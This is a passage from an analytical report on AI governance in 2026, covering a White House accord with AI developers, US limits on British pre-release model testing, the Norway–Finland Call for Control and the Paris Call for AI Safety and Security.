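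The accord's content is consistent with a similar process, since a draft that both Trump and the companies could veto would probably look much like it. The promise of outside evaluation is a weaker version of Amodei's first step, because a yearly visit from an auditor would satisfy it. The promise about hacking deals with accidents that three of the signatories had just disclosed. The signatories did not promise to slow down or to let the government test their models.

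On 9 October Trump's new AI task force went beyond the accord and said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. If the administration enforces this requirement, it will learn of more of the accidents that its channel to Beijing is meant to cover.

### How Washington controlled Britain's access

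The British government's AI Security Institute has often tested American models before their release, but developers give it access voluntarily. In early September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1, a model with strong cyber skills. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model.

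Politico reported a wider restriction on 24 September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the American government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays a senior official's explanation that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

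The official's claim seems to conflict with the institute's record, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Both can be true if American testers went first. Britain would then have kept its access but lost its place in the order, though a delay of a few weeks can amount to losing access when a developer is about to release its model.

The White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model release rather than ordering it to, but it had shown in June that it could restrict a company's models by order. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred everyone who was not an American national, including foreign employees of American companies, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access to the two models, and the department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s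 Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The administration made its request to OpenAI while the ban was still in force. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", but OpenAI agreed to the request.

CNBC later reported that the companies needed government approval for the lists of partners that could use their cyber models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports this requirement alongside a White House official's statement that taking part is "voluntary". Even if it is voluntary, a company that has just seen a competitor lose access to its foreign customers has good reason to take part.

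The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn the request about Britain. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models. He had lobbied for the change, and he said a recent summit with King Charles had helped conversations between ministers and technology executives. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he answered that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

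Britain lost and regained this access within weeks, despite its institute's large budget. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent", partly because he thinks the British institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. Britain could require such testing before a model is sold there, but that rule would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering outside the United States.

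### Leaders with knowledge, or authors of their own rules

On a favourable reading of 2026, developers used their knowledge of their own models to propose rules stricter than their government wanted. In June, Amodei published an essay and a legislative proposal, and promised substantial money to support the proposal. He wanted compulsory tests for cyber and biological dangers, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios also expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

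*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative, argues that costly rules would crush new companies and perhaps the open models that threaten Anthropic's business. It also questions the independence of evaluators. By its account, Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture for $1 billion over five years. Anthropic can afford the average of $200 million a year, but many start-ups could not. An evaluator with such a contract also has a lot to lose by displeasing its client. The article is hostile to Amodei, but this concern applies to any auditor that the company chooses and pays.

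The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in the 1970s that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and that it mainly benefits them. His argument fits some of the proposals better than others. Evaluators with badges and laptops burden the leading companies first, because the rules apply to frontier companies and legislators can exempt small ones. A joint limit on progress fits the argument better, because if every developer slows down by the same amount, the leading companies stay ahead. In September 2026 those were mainly Anthropic and OpenAI.

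The A/B testing request is harder to classify. An engineer would say that officials cannot review hundreds of small product experiments and would waste time trying, while a critic would object that companies privately obtained an exception to rules that nobody else could read. Publishing the draft and the joint comments would let outsiders judge whether the exception is as harmless as it sounds.

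### Developers outside the accord

The six signatories include all five developers whose computing power was compared earlier. They do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, or any company from outside the United States. The Seoul commitments had a wider group of signatories, which included China's Zhipu AI, as ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* noted at the time.

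For European users the gap is small, because the AI Act applies anyway and Mistral AI has signed the EU code. Meta refused to sign the EU code in 2025 but signed the accord, under which the companies write their own standards and face no fines. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step".

Chinese developers matter more for any plan to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes only one Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay at length, a hostile one from the state-run newspaper Global Times, which called the essay an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The accusation has some basis, since Amodei wants tighter chip controls on China as well as agreements with it.

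Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind American ones and advance at the same speed. If only the Americans slow to half speed, the Chinese catch up after 16 months. They might take longer, because they learn partly from American models, which would be improving more slowly. Amodei thinks that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. That may be true of a slowdown of a few months, but a longer one would need China's agreement, or export controls strong enough to slow its developers.

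## The Call for Control and the Paris Call, autumn 2026

Governments with little frontier compute also tried to lead in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, Norway and Finland launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. On 9 November, France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China signed neither text.

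Diplomats often call such countries middle powers, meaning states that can't impose a result alone but can organise others. By Epoch's estimate, countries other than the United States and China together hold about 18% of the world's AI compute, so neither group of signatory states can hold more than that.

### The G7's code and the Evian meeting

Both initiatives built on work by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that meets with the European Union. In May 2023, at a summit in Hiroshima, its leaders began a joint process on advanced AI. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, they published 11 principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Under the code, companies should test their models, report publicly what the models can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a common questionnaire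 on how they follow the code, but does not audit them.

Japan also set up a Friends Group for governments outside the G7 that support the process. A few large economies wrote the text and others joined later, as in the WTO's concentric circles. Norway, one of the later members, sent a delegation to the group's meeting in Tokyo, according to the Norwegian government speech *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*. In another speech, *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, a Norwegian representative warned of AI-enabled fraud and accepted that different national rules are a burden for global companies.

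France held the G7 presidency in 2026. At the Evian summit on 17 June, political leaders met the heads of AI companies, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). France also presided over the UN Security Council in September, when Altman and Amodei spoke there, according to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*. Including the Paris meeting, France chaired three gatherings with developers in five months. If Tallberg is right about what chairs learn in private, French officials were well placed to find out which promises the companies would sign.

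### How Norway and Finland gathered support

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched their text while many leaders were in New York for the UN General Assembly, because neither country chaired a forum it could use. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre was responding to concerns that people at AI companies had voiced.

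The number of supporters depends on the date and on whether one counts people or states. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders on 21 September. They represented 20 states and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, the Dutch government published a version from 21 countries and the Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Countries that had not joined by then included the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India.

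The first version already carried 22 names, so the two governments must have consulted others before publishing it. This is entrepreneurial leadership in Young's sense. They also made the text easy to accept by keeping it to about a page, setting no deadlines and asking for no money. The text also warns against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which probably made it more attractive to supporters such as Kenya and South Africa.

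Canada, another early supporter, had belonged to the Toronto Group in the ozone talks, as had Norway and Finland. That group included the United States, the largest producer of CFCs. The new coalition is larger, but none of its members is as important in AI as the United States was in CFC production. In Zartman's account, the core group normally includes the main contenders, but both were missing from this coalition.

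UN Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the initiative on the day of its launch and encouraged experts from frontier developers to work with the UN's scientific panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The panel published its first thematic brief the same day.

### Three demands and a new institution

The Call contains one demand for each of three groups:

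- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

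The demand for mandatory testing is directed at an odd audience, since a company can promise to test its own models, but only a government can make testing compulsory for all of the company's competitors. Most of the governments behind the Call could require it only for models sold in their own markets.

The proposed institution would respond to what models can do, without waiting for an accident. Suppose states agreed to meet whenever a model could break into a power company's control system, without human help, in at least half of its attempts. The model succeeds in 9 of 20 attempts when the developer tests it, but in 11 of 20 when a government laboratory tests it with better tools. The institution would need rules on whose result counts, how quickly the developer must report it and what governments may decide once they meet. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of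 frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call specifies no thresholds and leaves such details to later negotiations.

Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear safety and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It also helps members use nuclear technology peacefully, so they get something in return for accepting inspectors. The Call's promise of expertise for every region could begin a similar exchange. But inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, whereas a developer can copy a model without leaving much trace. Norway and Finland also had to begin without either of today's leading powers, while an American president proposed the IAEA in 1953 and the Soviet Union helped found it.

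The General Assembly could probably create the institution over American objections, as it did when it appointed the scientific panel. Such a body could write standards and convene governments. It could also use national institutes' tests of models already on sale, since the institutes can buy access like any other customer. But a model can be tested before its release only if the developer cooperates, and its home state may tell it not to.

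On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for a narrower body. It would set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents, which should eventually become public, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). A register would be easier to start than a system of thresholds, because the victim of an incident can report it even if the developer does not. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the letter. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, did not, and has argued that recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks. Even if he is right, standards for containing models during tests would be a sensible response.

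Some critics consider the approach too slow. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, argues that a global agreement takes years to negotiate, while companies carry on as before. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with fines in the billions or prison sentences for executives.

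His criticism applies most directly to the European Commission, which supported the Call but can already evaluate models and fine their developers. In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. If she is right, the Call matters more to countries such as Kenya and Moldova, which have no comparable power over the developers.

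### What the Paris signatories promised

Unlike the September text, the Paris Call has companies among its signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as the first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign. Four civil society and research organisations also signed, including Bengio's LawZero.

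| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Initiators | Norway and Finland | France |
| First signatories | 20 states and the European Commission | 6 states, 10 companies and 4 other organisations |
| Evaluation | Compulsory testing before release, independent evaluators | Common framework, independent evaluators, public repository |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Early warning and reporting |
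| International body | Explore an institution for standards, verification and thresholds | Study a mechanism for cooperation |

Governments, researchers and developers promised to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It will focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories want to use the international network of safety institutes to make results easier to compare. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

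A standard format would help because safety figures are hard to interpret without context. One company may report that its model refused 95% of dangerous requests, and another may report 90%. The second result is more impressive if the first company tried 100 simple prompts and the second had experts attack its model for a month. A good format would record who tested the model, how and for how long. The format's value also depends on who decides which findings are too sensitive to publish.

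On accountability, developers promised to disclose known risks, give qualified outside experts the means to test their models, build in shutdown mechanisms and strengthen internal oversight. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. For example, if an American developer's AI agent shut down a Dutch hospital, the hospital would want to know whether it could sue the developer and in which country.

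The signatories also promised to improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control. They will study whether this requires a new international mechanism. According to ABC Color, governments also plan secure channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. An employee might use one to report an accident that a company had kept quiet, so governments would rely a little less on companies' own reports.

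Most of the developers' promises resemble those in the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. The governments' promises on liability and whistleblowers go further than those in most earlier summit texts. Outsiders can also check later whether the repository exists.

### One word in two official versions

The French and Canadian governments published slightly different English texts of the Paris Call on the same day. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), participants agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version omits verification.

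Evaluation measures how dangerous a model is, while verification checks whether a signatory has kept its promises. The French version mentions verification in a summary of the discussion, not in any of the three commitments, so removing the word cancels no specific promise. But a government that later proposes inspections could quote the French version to show that the signatories already considered verification urgent, and an opponent could quote the Canadian version in response.

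### Why fewer states signed in Paris

Five of the six states that supported the Paris Call, all but France, had also supported the Call for Control. The other 15 of the Call for Control's first 20 state supporters did not support the Paris Call.

Attendance explains much of this. According to ABC Color, the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone joined France. Six of these nine governments signed. None of the 15 missing states took part, though it is unclear whether France had invited them. Nobody officially represented the EU either, according to the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan*.

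What the two texts said probably mattered too. Governments that endorsed the September text were mainly asking companies and the UN to act, while those that signed in Paris promised to act themselves, and new liability rules or whistleblower protections may require legislation. Ministries usually take longer to approve such promises, and the Paris text remains open, so more governments could still join.

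Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but were not on the first list. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* (2026) names Japan as an endorser, but the Canadian government's list does not include it. After the meeting, the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation but stressed that states could choose different ways to oversee models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Her remarks are consistent with some reluctance to accept a common framework, but they are only indirect evidence of it.

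Some governments may also have hesitated to sign a text that the United States had not signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting. Six days later, Britain and Japan joined an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, along with Australia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and others, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had supported the Call for Control, and this did not keep them out of the American group. Fear of Washington is therefore not a very convincing explanation on its own, at least for mild texts like these.

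The American declaration shows why middle powers struggle to gain leverage by forming a coalition. They need chips and investment from the country whose developers they want to influence. Washington can also offer each of them a separate place in its supply chain, much as major powers offer side deals to members of a trade coalition. But a place in the supply chain does not guarantee special treatment. The day after Singapore signed, the United States included it among the countries covered by its new chip rule.

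### Why companies signed without their home states

Mistral AI and Cohere signed together with their home states, France and Canada. The other eight companies signed without theirs. Four of them are American, and the rest come from Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan.

A common framework could save these companies money. Suppose six governments each want their own safety test before a new model goes on sale, and each test costs the developer 2 units, for a total of 12. If all six accept a single test that costs 4, the developer saves 8, even if the United States stays out, because the tests are for foreign markets. The promise to clarify liability is also useful, because a company can more easily insure against a risk that the law defines.

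Signatories also have a role in writing the framework, as the commitment covers developers as well as governments and researchers. Google and Meta may have less influence on it if they do not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to host evaluators, so signing was also a fairly easy way for them to show that they took the summer's accidents seriously.

The Paris commitments concern testing, reporting and responsibility, so companies could sign without agreeing on how fast AI should develop. Mistral could sign alongside OpenAI and Anthropic even though, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026), it had refused to join the American calls for a slowdown and saw them as a tactic to protect the Americans' lead.

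The American government's absence weakens the promises made by American companies. Signatories commit to follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This commitment may add little for an American developer until the United States adopts such standards. Washington could also ask companies again to keep unreleased models from foreign testers, as it did until October. OpenAI would then have to choose between that request and its promise in Paris.

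OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about 48% of the computing power used by the five leading developers compared earlier. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI used the rest and are not on the list. The Paris Call covers none of the five if one counts only developers whose home states also signed.

Some governments had commercial reasons to take part. Global News reports that Canada had recently announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere. A government that owns or funds a developer may be less strict with it, which makes independent evaluation more important.

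### Critics and organisers

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, criticised the Paris Call as too weak, and notes that the text sets no shared limits on risk. Each company can still decide for itself which models are too dangerous to release, as under the Seoul commitments. CeSIA had helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), a campaign that urged governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026. France presented the Paris Call seven weeks before that deadline.

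Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the contents but told Global News that such promises fail without regulators to follow up on them. According to Libnanews, the French communiqué includes no timetable or penalties, so the Paris Call will be harder to check than the White House accord was once it had dates.

The organisers emphasise that governments and companies accepted the same priorities. Several governments at the meeting did not sign, so President Emmanuel Macron's statement that he had secured "commitments from everyone" on independent assessment, incident alerts and accountability, quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), is too broad. The French presidency also described the text as the first to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. Sixteen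 companies had made joint promises in Seoul, but in a separate document from the governments, whereas in Paris companies and governments signed the same document.

Macron also defends the text as a beginning. In an interview with *Les Echos* about the dangers of AI, especially to children, he said that "the start of a regulation of frontier AI" was taking shape. He promised to promote European rules and press the Americans, Canadians and others to follow, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). There is a precedent, since the voluntary Seoul commitments later became a source for the EU code. But French priorities have changed before. Macron's government hosted the 2025 summit, which largely set safety aside.

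The EU is one place where supporters of the two texts could make a promise binding without American consent. Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reports that Estonia and Finland asked for a common EU arrangement for responding to serious AI incidents at a summit in Dublin on 13 November. Nobody expected major decisions from the informal meeting, and the leaders focused more on investment and faster adoption of AI.

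### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain signed neither text at first, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he hoped to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. At the Paris meeting he offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. According to Libnanews, his government wants to advance international standards and promote uses of AI such as treating cancer and dementia.

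The G20 includes 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union. Among its members are the United States, China and the home states of all ten companies that signed in Paris. An agreement there could cover most of the world's AI compute, far more than any coalition of middle powers could. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the text or weaken it until it resembled the New Delhi declaration.

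Britain has some advantages as a broker. It brought China to Bletchley, and it has not endorsed the UN-linked institution that Washington is likely to oppose. But its institute depends on American cooperation, which gives Britain a reason to avoid confronting Washington.

The Paris signatories could help Britain by finishing their standard format for test results before the G20 leaders meet. Britain could then present a working document instead of a general request for cooperation. The United States could still reject the format, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft would have helped to write it.
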